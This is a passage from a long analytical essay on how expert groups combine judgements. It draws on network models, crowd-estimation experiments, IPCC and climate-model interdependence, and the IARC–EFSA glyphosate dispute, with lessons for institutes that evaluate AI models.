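Zollman claimed that the three networks ranked in the same order whatever the difference between the two methods' success rates. In his simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new method's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%.

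Larger groups also gained little from sparse connections. With Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers found the truth in 99.12% of simulations when connected in a complete network and in 100% when connected in a cycle. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. The advantage of sparse networks grew when researchers collected less data per round, since small samples are more often misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable in this model, but in most settings they found that the networks differed only in speed.

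They also doubt that hiding data is a sensible remedy where the effect does occur, because it occurs when good data are scarce and hiding some would leave the group with even less. The group could instead require more evidence before it drops a method, or include researchers who continue to explore both. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse, and when they do so often enough, complete networks do better than cycles. More communication also helps in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants try to sway the community towards their own view, because the results of honest researchers then need to reach everyone.

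AI evaluation meets some of the conditions for Zollman's effect. There are few evaluators, and they often work with small samples, such as the UK institute's ten attempts on its cyber range. But officials rarely need to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 50.1%. When an AI model completes an attack that all its predecessors failed, keeping the result from other institutes would mostly delay them. Zollman's model better supports a rule that somebody should continue testing after the first negative result.

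### What happens when people see one another's estimates

Zollman's researchers gather new evidence in every round. In much expert advice, people instead revise their judgements after seeing what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich to answer each of several factual questions five times. Between answers, some saw the average of the other participants' estimates, some saw all the individual estimates, and a control group saw neither.

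Participants who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the correct answer tended to fall near the edge of the range or outside it, making the group a less reliable guide for an observer. Participants also became more confident without good reason.

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity explains how this can happen. If the spread shrinks and the average does not move, the members' average squared error falls by the same amount. In the earlier example, three institutes estimated a success rate of 20%, 30% and 55% when the truth was 40%. Suppose each learns that the average is 35% and moves four-fifths of the way towards it. Their new estimates are 32%, 34% and 39%. Each is closer to the truth than before, but the average is still 35%. A minister who saw only the new estimates would think the question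 nearly settled, even though the truth now lies outside their range.

Seeing others' estimates can therefore help individuals without helping the group. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six people guessed proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is compatible with what Lorenz and colleagues found about groups. Sharing estimates is riskier when most people start with the same bias. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, estimates in such a crowd gather around the biased answer, so people appear to agree on an answer that can be far from the truth.

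Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a more favourable result in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities, such as the number of sweets in a photograph, then revised their answers twice after seeing their contacts' average estimate. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of contacts. In centralised ones, one member was connected to everyone else and so influenced them all. Control groups were told nothing about others' answers.

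The average estimate in the decentralised networks became more accurate. People whose first guesses were good tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central member's first guess and was more likely to get worse. It improved when that guess was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer.

These results do not support a general rule that social influence helps or harms. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) calls the question "ill-defined", because in its model the outcome depends on how diverse and accurate the group was at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) analysed four experimental datasets with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the same network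 could improve one group's estimates and worsen another's, depending on how the first estimates were distributed. An AI panel that influences every institute might therefore improve their judgements on some questions and worsen them on others.

### When groups search for a solution

When people search among many possible solutions, rather than estimate a quantity, copying a colleague's success may stop them from finding a better one. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts studied such a search in 2012 with 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people drilled for imaginary oil on a map. Each player chose a point in every round, learned how much it yielded, and saw the choices and yields of three contacts. The map had one main peak that was hard to find, and earlier research suggested that groups with slow communication would do better on such a map.

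All the players had the same number of contacts, but the networks differed in how many steps separated one player from another. Groups did better in networks where information could travel quickly. Players copied one another more when their contacts were also connected to each other, as the theory predicts. But a player who found a good spot helped the whole group sooner in a fast network, and this advantage outweighed any loss of exploration.

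Other experiments suggest that sharing less can help. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) concludes from models and experiments that diverse search helps on difficult problems. It lists Mason and Watts among the studies in which limiting information sometimes helped, though their main finding was that groups did better when information spread quickly. The experiments support exploring several options more strongly than they support keeping people uninformed, which is only one way of getting them to explore.

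### Private judgement first, comparison afterwards

The order in which people disclose their judgements matters even if they all reason perfectly. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag containing mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, hears the earlier announcements, and then announces which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out your evidence. The second announcement tips the balance slightly towards red, so you say "red" too, and nobody after you can learn that you drew mostly blue.

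Economists call this an information cascade, and groups in laboratory experiments waste private information this way. Participants who follow their own evidence instead of the crowd can help those who come after them, because their announcements add new information.

Institutes that announce their verdicts one after another can be wrong more often than institutes that judge separately. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each institute has private evidence that points to the right one 70% of the time. Suppose also that an institute follows its own evidence when the earlier verdicts and its own evidence balance out. Once either answer leads by two announcements, every later institute rationally repeats it, even if its own evidence points the other way. The leading answer is right with probability 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. With eleven institutes, about 15%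 of cases end in agreement on the wrong answer, and adding more institutes would not reduce this. If the eleven had judged separately and followed the majority, they would have been wrong 8% of the time.

Judging before comparing verdicts addresses this cascade. Publishing the evidence rather than the verdict alone would also prevent it, since everyone could count the marbles. In Zollman's research model, people already share their data, and the group fails because they stop collecting more, so preventing that failure requires someone to keep testing.

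Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire privately and anonymously. A coordinator then sends them a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with the arguments behind them, and they may revise their own. After one or more further rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers, usually as a mean or median. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the first round records what people thought before they knew the others' answers.

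Researchers disagree about whether the later rounds improve accuracy. The method resembles the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which feedback did not help the group. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls that result surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Arguments may be more useful than averages because they can show an expert that one side overlooked something, rather than only that others disagree.

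A coordinator can keep the answers experts give before and after they share findings. The first set shows how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another, which the later answers can't show. If the later answers are closer together, a reader with both sets can check whether new evidence or arguments explain the change.

### How far this applies to expert institutions

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who spent a short time on questions with known answers. They usually saw numbers or yields and had little chance to ask how someone had obtained them. Institutes, by contrast, can exchange logs, code and reasons, and may find a fault that averaging would not remove. For example, a second laboratory that learned which stain Palmer had used could have tried a different one.

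The experiments may also exaggerate the harm of central influence among experts. The person at the centre of Becker's centralised groups had no particular reason to know more than the others. In the models of opinion-sharing that Zollman reviews, groups do best when more reliable members have more connections. A panel chosen for its expertise could therefore deserve more influence than a randomly chosen volunteer, if governments can tell which experts are reliable on the question at hand. A good record in one field of AI research may be a poor guide to an expert's reliability on that question.

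Experts who refuse to change their minds may not be the accurate ones, although they tended to be in Becker's decentralised groups. An institute may keep its estimate because it has better evidence or because its minister has already repeated the figure in public. Recording a judgement privately before comparing it with others avoids some of this pressure, whereas announcing it to the press could make it harder to correct.

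Private first judgements are also less independent than they look if the institutes used the same test. Sealing the answers until all are complete would prevent copying, but answers based on the same test would still amount to fewer independent assessments than there are institutes.

Zollman's model has a closer parallel in how institutes choose what to test. An institute that wrongly suspects an AI model of having a dangerous capability will probably keep testing and discover the mistake, but one that wrongly concludes the model is harmless may move its staff to other work and run no more tests that could correct it. The parallel is imperfect because incidents after release can reveal a hazard that nobody is looking for, though by then the model may already have harmed people.

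## Climate science: one assessment drawing on many national models

For almost four decades, climate science has combined a central assessment with separate national research. One international body reviews the evidence for all governments, while research centres in about fifteen countries build and run their own climate models. The models' output is public, so researchers can measure how often the same errors appear in different models.

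### How the IPCC reaches an agreed text

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. According to its fact sheet *What literature does the IPCC assess?* (2024), it conducts no research, runs no models and makes no measurements. Its reports rely entirely on other people's studies.

Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and an elected Bureau chooses authors from them. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, lists the criteria as expertise and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors divide into three working groups on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. The physical science group for the next report has 193 authors and review editors from 62 countries, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Seventh Assessment Report*.

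Experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the replies, as its fact sheet on the review process (2024) explains. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. They "accept" the much longer chapters behind it as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing the wording. According to the IPCC's 2021 fact sheet on approval, authors may afterwards change the chapters only to make minor edits or to keep them consistent with the summary.

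Governments can use the approval session to influence what most readers see. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia, a major oil producer, won more prominence for carbon capture and storage in a 2022 report. But four researchers at the Carnegie Institution found that approval often made summaries clearer, though a bit longer, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. One of the four, Chris Field, was not independent of the process, since he had co-chaired an IPCC working group.

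Governments that have agreed to every line find it harder to dispute the result later. The scholarly chapter *Governmental approval* quotes a former IPCC chair, Rajendra Pachauri, telling governments they had "full ownership" of a report's contents. But this process also means that objections tend to change the wording before publication instead of appearing beside it. IPCC rules allow governments to have differing views recorded when they cannot reach consensus. Bommasani also counts the published review comments as a record of dissent, but a minister who reads only the summary will not see them.

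### Shared experiments on separate models

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called parametrisations. Modelling centres choose different formulas, which is one reason their models predict different amounts of warming.

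The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) sets experiments that each participating centre runs on its own model. One experiment abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the simulated atmosphere, another raises the concentration by 1% a year, and others simulate the recent past or a future emissions scenario. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, trace such comparisons back to the late 1980s. The results became open to all researchers with the project's third phase, CMIP3.

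The IPCC uses the results heavily but does not run the project. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt wrote in *CMIP5 simulations* (2011) that the modelling community itself had "proposed, conceived and specified" the project's fifth phase.

CMIP is close to a common core of tests, except that each centre uses a different climate model. The centres share the experiment and some input data, so a mistake in a prescribed emissions scenario would affect them all. A badly chosen cloud formula, however, affects only the centres that use it.

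Running the same experiments on different models also makes their disagreements easier to interpret. When two models are given the same carbon dioxide and one warms much more, the difference probably comes from how they represent the climate. One aim of CMIP5 was to find out why models respond differently to similar conditions (Taylor and colleagues, 2012).

### How many independent models there are

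The IPCC's 2007 report based most of its projections on simple averages over about two dozen models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models this collection was equivalent to. They took 24 models from CMIP3 and compared their simulations of 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. For each quantity, they mapped where each model was too high or too low, then compared the models' maps. They compared errors because accurate models would give similar results even if they had been developed independently.

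The models' error maps had much in common. For rainfall, their correlations with the average map of all 24 models ranged from 0.52 for the most unusual model to 0.81 for the most typical. Correlations between pairs of models averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity modelled.

Pennell and Reichler then subtracted the shared pattern from each map to see whether the models were similar in other ways. They used two methods to estimate the effective number from the remainder. One compares errors at places far apart, which should show almost no correlation across a large set of independent models but will often correlate by chance in a small set. The size of these chance correlations therefore indicates how many independent models there are.

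The other method starts with a table of the correlations between every pair of models and calculates its eigenvalues, which describe how the errors divide among unrelated patterns:

effective number = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If the errors of 24 models are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is 24²/24, or 24. If the errors are identical, one eigenvalue is 24 and the rest are zero, so the result is 1.

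For the northern hemisphere, the first method gave about 9 effective models and the second gave 7.5. Estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15. When Pennell and Reichler did not remove the shared error, the second method gave only three or four.

A government that wants to know how far the average model might be from the truth should use the lower figure, because it includes the models' shared error. Even three or four may be too high for this purpose. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), whereas the formula for the effective number when averaging estimates has r in place of r². At a correlation of 0.4, 24 models would count as 5.1 by the eigenvalue formula but 2.4 for averaging.

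The method may also exaggerate the overlap. Quantities with smooth, large-scale errors, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, gave the lowest effective numbers of models. Two unrelated smooth maps can easily match by chance, so some of the apparent similarity may come from the quantity being compared and not from the models. Pennell and Reichler also acknowledge that they studied the present climate, and that models with similar errors there may project different future trends.

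Models that come from the same centre or share code account for little of the overlap. Nine pairs of models had clearly correlated errors, and the models in each pair had one of these links. But removing six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler extrapolated that one more model would add 1% to 1.5% to the information in the collection, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent.

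Some climate scientists object to the assumption that models scatter evenly around the truth. The blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) calculates that under this assumption, the models in the IPCC's 2007 report would put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, between 2.7 and 3.4 °C with 90% confidence. The post calls this absurd, and the IPCC's own likely range was 2 to 4.5 °C. An alternative is to treat the real climate like one more model in the collection, which could lie anywhere within the spread. Adding models then gives a fuller picture of what could happen, but does not keep making the average more exact.

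Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of the models predicted temperature significantly better than the full collection, so discarding some models is not an obvious remedy.

### Why models from different countries resemble one another

One reason for the overlap is that centres copy code. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. Many of the groups consisted of models known to be related, such as models from one institution, models with the same atmospheric component or successive versions of one model.

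Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, extended this kind of analysis to the next generation of models. The new models agreed better with observations, and the poorest models had disappeared. But most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other models. They concluded that this interdependence makes collections of models harder to interpret but "largely goes unnoticed".

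Kuma and colleagues traced the code of climate models through publications and documentation. They followed 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and concentrated on the atmosphere because clouds cause much of the disagreement about warming. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries, but belonged to only 14 families (12 in the final version presented by Kuma (2023)).

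The three largest model families supplied 50% of the model runs in CMIP3, 52% in CMIP5 and about 70% in CMIP6. In CMIP6 these families descended from models at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and Britain's Hadley Centre. The American code is public, and many European centres are licensed to use the European code. Few models abroad are related to those with private code, such as the Canadian and Russian ones. Centres therefore adopted the code that was easiest to obtain, whether or not it was the best.

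A country can adapt an existing model to its own needs at a much lower cost than building one from scratch. New Zealand, for example, adapted the British model to reduce errors over the Southern Ocean, and an Indian institute focused on the South Asian monsoon. Such work adds local expertise, but the resulting models share assumptions with those already used at other centres.

Related models do not always give similar results. In CMIP6, every model in the Hadley Centre's family had an above-average climate sensitivity, while sensitivity varied widely within the American and European families. Kuma and colleagues tested how much ancestry affects the overall average by giving less weight to models with many relatives. Average climate sensitivity was 0.47 °C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 when all models were weighted equally, but 0.06 °C higher when they were weighted by ancestry.

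They also compared the strength of climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. Their measure of the gap between the two generations fell from 67 to 37 milliwatts per square metre per degree when each family had equal weight. It rose to 82 when each country had equal weight and to 92 when each institute did. Agreement between generations does not prove that either is right, and weighting by ancestry made some other differences larger. Still, the result gives little support for treating models as independent because they come from different countries.

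The IPCC has partly adjusted to this problem. Several CMIP6 models had a much higher climate sensitivity than other evidence supported. In its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore stopped using the model average to estimate sensitivity and instead combined several kinds of evidence, such as observed warming and the climate of the distant past. It still used simple averages elsewhere in the report.

### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

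In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the last decade of the century. It stated in the heading above these figures that they excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. Satellite measurements had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, and researchers could not explain this well enough with existing models to predict how it would continue.

The IPCC summary mentioned the omission. It gave an example in which ice loss grew in proportion to temperature, which would add 10 to 20 cm to the upper end of the range. It also warned that larger increases were possible and gave no upper bound. The climate modeller Meehl later listed this example in slides as one way to estimate sea-level rise. But the previous report had given a range of 9 to 88 cm, so a reader who compared only the headline figures might have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

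| IPCC report | Range across scenarios for about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice-sheet change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Uncertainty about rapid change in West Antarctica left out |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Left out of the range, with an example in the text |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Partly included, with a warning about a possible Antarctic collapse |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Poorly understood processes shown separately, with a rise approaching 2 m |

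The start and end dates differ slightly between reports, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala criticised the 2007 report in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* that year. They argued that emphasising consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. Since governments already accepted the basic science, they thought explaining extreme possibilities had become more important. They wanted assessments to give more weight to evidence from outside the models, such as observations and past climates, and to explore disagreements among experts.

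*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer, draws on IPCC documents and interviews with people involved. It attributes the missing Antarctic estimate partly to new observations, which had made scientists less certain, and partly to how the IPCC chose authors and organised their work. On this account, the omission arose among the scientists before governments negotiated the summary, so freedom from government pressure would not have prevented it.

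National bodies produced their own higher estimates within two years. In 2008 a Dutch government committee on flood defence used 65 to 130 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 as its upper range for the Dutch coast, including the sinking of the land. In 2009 British scientists added an extreme scenario of 93 to 190 cm to the UK's climate projections, for planners who had to consider unlikely but damaging outcomes. Both countries started from largely the same science as the IPCC, but they looked for the high rises that the designer of a flood barrier most needs to know about, which an assessment of the likely range can leave out.

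### Whether scientists err towards caution

Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer proposed a more general explanation in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). Scientists value restraint, scepticism and objectivity, so they may demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The four pointed to several effects of warming that earlier assessments had underestimated, including sea-level rise, and found fewer overestimates.

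A bias of this kind would be a common-cause failure that shared code or data could not explain. Scientists in different countries could all understate a hazard because they had learned the same professional habits. The evidence for this bias is limited. Brysse and colleagues drew on selected cases, not a full count of IPCC projections that turned out too high or too low. Oppenheimer also co-wrote all three critiques, so they are not three separate investigations.

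Some IPCC errors have also overstated the effects of warming. The 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that was far too early and not based on sound research. Some CMIP6 models likewise overestimated climate sensitivity, but the assessment corrected for this.

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary so that published ranges don't appear more certain than they are. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they base their stated confidence in a finding on the evidence and how far the literature agrees. They also use "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. A likely range for sea level therefore leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value will lie outside it, so readers who treat its upper end as a maximum may be badly prepared.

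This vocabulary existed in 2007 but did not prevent the sea-level problem, because the authors did not think they knew enough to assign a probability. Readers also cannot tell from it whether every author is moderately confident or half are very confident and the rest are not. Private estimates from individual authors would show which.

After the glacier error became public, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its 2010 report found the process successful overall but recommended changes. It asked lead authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views, and review editors to make sure the text reflected genuine controversies. It also advised authors to give numerical probabilities only where they had enough evidence.

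That last recommendation prevents false precision, but it can also keep a poorly understood hazard out of the figures that planners use. The IPCC's 2021 report, published fourteen years after the one that Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised, found a better compromise. It left poorly understood ice-sheet processes out of its likely range but stated, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It also discussed other low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes separately from its main projections. Governments could therefore see the more extreme possibility without mistaking it for the central forecast.

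### Whether the IPCC stimulated national research

There is some evidence that the IPCC encouraged research. Taylor and colleagues expected CMIP5 to address questions that had come up during work on the 2007 report, in time for the next one. Schmidt described centres around the world "racing" to add their results to the CMIP5 archive. National governments paid for much of this work. In slides on the American contribution, Large called the computers of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and the Department of Energy decisive.

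The growth of CMIP shows that a central assessment can coexist with many national modelling centres, but not that the IPCC caused the growth. Several model families began before the IPCC or around when it was founded. Over the same years, computers became cheaper, satellites supplied more data and public concern about the climate grew. No comparable group of countries went without the IPCC, so nobody can say how many models would exist if governments had relied on national assessments alone.

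The effect on diversity is even harder to determine. Centres that prepare the standard experiments for an IPCC deadline have less computing time and staff for their own questions. They may also copy an established model to finish on time. The rising share of the largest model families in CMIP6 fits this explanation, but publicly available code alone could have produced it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what the centres would have built without a deadline.

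National assessments have continued alongside the IPCC, but they often rely on the same models. NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina, compared the CMIP3 and CMIP5 projections used in connection with the third US National Climate Assessment and took their agreement as further validation of the assessment's findings. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman showed that many CMIP5 models descended from CMIP3 models, so the agreement was weaker confirmation than it would have been between independent models.

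A national or regional body can do more to reduce this overlap. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), based in British Columbia, considered models' ancestry when selecting them for detailed Canadian projections. Its initial set of 16 models covers 10 of the 14 families that Kuma and colleagues identified. Half the set still comes from the two largest families, though these also contain the widest range of results.

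### The US National Climate Assessment

A 1990 law requires the US government to assess the effects of climate change on the country at least every four years. The fifth National Climate Assessment appeared in November 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract that supplied most of the programme's staff and dismissed the nearly 400 scientists working on the sixth. By early July, the website hosting the earlier assessments had gone offline.

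Later that month, the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists it had chosen. They argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than most people believed. More than 80 climate scientists then published a detailed rebuttal. The government could still replace a broad national review with the views of a small group, even though it had hundreds of researchers available.

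In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC as well, but the IPCC's work continued. The team writing its next physical science report met in Paris in December 2025 and in Santiago in April 2026, according to the IPCC's *Working Group I The Physical Science Basis*. The IPCC scheduled expert review of the first draft for 10 August to 2 October.

But the IPCC's members decide by consensus, and this has kept them from agreeing on a timeline for its main reports. Many governments want the reports finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others want more time to study them (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). They failed to agree in Peru in October 2025. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that the uncertainty had become stressful for authors and for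 scientists who wanted to submit research in time. A further session in Bangkok in March 2026 produced no formal decision, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

One government could therefore stop its own national assessment within weeks but could not stop the international one. But a minority of governments could delay the international timetable for everyone. Having both kinds offers some protection, because political decisions that disrupt one need not disrupt the other.

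An international assessment cannot replace lost research. In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where the largest family of CMIP6 models began. Centres abroad can keep developing their copies of the center's code, but they would have to find and correct the remaining errors without the people who know the code best.

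## Chemicals and medicines: several authorities judging the same evidence

Climate science has many national models but one main international assessment. For chemicals and medicines, several authorities often judge the same company studies separately. These authorities can back one another up in three ways.

*Separate data* means that somebody repeats a test or runs a new one. *Separate judgements on shared data* means that two authorities read the same studies and each decides for itself. *Reliance* means that an authority adopts some or all of another's judgement instead of doing the work again.

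| Arrangement | Example | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | A second laboratory tests the same weedkiller on rats | Chance results, fraud or carelessness in the first laboratory | Weaknesses in a test design that both laboratories use |
| Separate judgements on shared data | Two regulators read the same company's trials | Misreadings and doubtful statistical choices | Faults in the trials that the company's reports do not reveal |
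| Reliance | A small country accepts a large one's approval | Errors in any part that the second authority rechecks | Everything else the first authority got wrong |

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used herbicide in the world and the active ingredient of Roundup, which Monsanto developed. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". EFSA had started from a report by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment.

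Portier, Armstrong and colleagues defended IARC's verdict in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016), a commentary with 94 signatories, several of whom had sat in IARC's group of 17 experts. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who all worked for EFSA or the German institute, replied for the European side in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). Neither paper is neutral, but together they show where the two bodies disagreed.

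EFSA's conclusion directly contradicted IARC's, because both were about hazard, a substance's capacity to cause harm at some level of exposure. People often explain the split by saying that IARC judges hazard and regulators judge risk, the likelihood of harm at the exposures people actually have. That distinction explains a third verdict, but not EFSA's. In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but judged that people were unlikely to be at risk from their diet. The panel's verdict and IARC's could both be correct.

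The two bodies also used different evidence. IARC uses only evidence that outsiders can examine, so it relied on summaries of the manufacturers' animal studies that other authorities had published more than a decade earlier. EFSA had the full reports, including five valid studies that IARC did not consider. Tarazona and colleagues give this as one reason for the different outcome.

But Portier and colleagues point out that in one of the extra studies, from 1997, three kinds of tumour became more common in mice as the dose rose. EFSA therefore had more signs of a possible effect than IARC, as well as more studies without one. Its verdict depended on how its experts treated those signs.

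### The same mice, two statistical tests

An older study that both bodies used shows how much the choice of test mattered. It recorded kidney tumours in male mice at four doses:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. On these counts, a standard one-sided trend test gives about a 3% probability that chance alone would produce a trend this strong. A pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the untreated group, gives a probability of 32% for the highest dose. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if the probability is below 5%, so the trend is significant but the pairwise difference is not. The trend's significance depends on using a one-sided test, since the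 two-sided version gives about 7%.

IARC counted the trend as evidence. The European reviewers gave it less weight, partly because no pairwise comparison was significant. Portier and colleagues reply that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, and that the guidelines cited by the Europeans recommend them. They have a good case on this point, because a non-significant pairwise comparison is weak evidence of safety. If a chemical raised the frequency of a tumour from 1% to 6%, a one-sided comparison of 50 dosed and 50 untreated animals would reach significance only about 12% of the time.

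The European reviewers had other reasons for caution. The highest dose was almost five times the recommended maximum for such studies, and the mice lost weight and showed changes in the liver and bladder. Tarazona and colleagues argue that general poisoning of this kind can cause tumours that lower doses would not. Portier and colleagues see no serious toxic effects in the reports, only slight weight loss. Tarazona and colleagues also stress that examining many tumour types in a dozen studies will produce some trends by chance.

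Toxicologists compare a study with *historical controls*, untreated animals from earlier studies, to help recognise chance results. In one mouse study, lymphomas rose from none of 51 untreated males to 5 of 51 at the highest dose. The increase looks less alarming beside another study in the collection, where 4 of 50 untreated males had lymphomas. Such comparisons can mislead if the animals or laboratories differ. According to Portier and colleagues, only one of the mouse studies used the same strain as the historical data that the German institute cited, and that study came more than ten years after the data. Tarazona and colleagues say they preferred historical figures from the laboratory that ran the study, when the laboratory had reported them.

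### Human studies and commercial products

The two bodies interpreted the same human studies differently. Some case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The only cohort study, which followed people who used pesticides over time, found no clear link. EFSA's experts gave the cohort study more weight because such studies are less prone to some kinds of bias.

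Portier and colleagues object that the cohort included only 92 cases of the disease, compared with 650 in a pooled case-control analysis, and that a median follow-up of 6.7 years was probably too short for cancer to develop. In the cohort, the estimated risk among users was 1.1 times that of non-users, with a range from 0.7 to 1.9, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

The bodies also judged slightly different things. IARC treats glyphosate and the products that contain it as one agent, because farmers are exposed to the products. The EU process assesses the active ingredient on its own first, and then each product. Tarazona and colleagues found no sign that pure glyphosate damages genes, except at doses that kill cells, but said they could not rule out such damage from some products.

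### What governments learned from the split

If only one body had reported, governments would have seen a single classification and might not have known how much it depended on a statistical choice. The dispute also drew attention to the products' other ingredients and the secrecy of the manufacturers' studies. Portier and colleagues complained that outsiders could not check conclusions based on confidential reports and that the German report named no authors.

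In 2017, more than a million Europeans petitioned the EU to ban glyphosate and to base approvals on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU did not ban it, but the dispute led to a 2019 law that made companies' safety studies public early in the approval process. Independent scientists can now check data that previously only regulators saw.

Such disagreements are common, and the EU is sometimes stricter than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had classified. The classifications matched for about half. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11, though eight of those 11 came from IARC's recent reviews. Some of the differences arose because one body had judged later, with newer studies.

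### Reviews and rulings to 2026

Since then, authorities have mostly sought new data or reassessed the old. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazards for the EU, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. In 2025 a group led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute published a study of 1,020 rats. According to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, a Romanian news report, the rats received pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products from before birth until 104 weeks of age, at doses as low as the EU's acceptable daily intake. The researchers reported more leukaemia and more tumours in several organs.

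The German institute objected that some of these tumours did not become more common with higher doses, and asked for the raw data. In September 2026 the chemicals agency decided that the study did not justify a new classification. EFSA then had six months to judge what the study means for risk.

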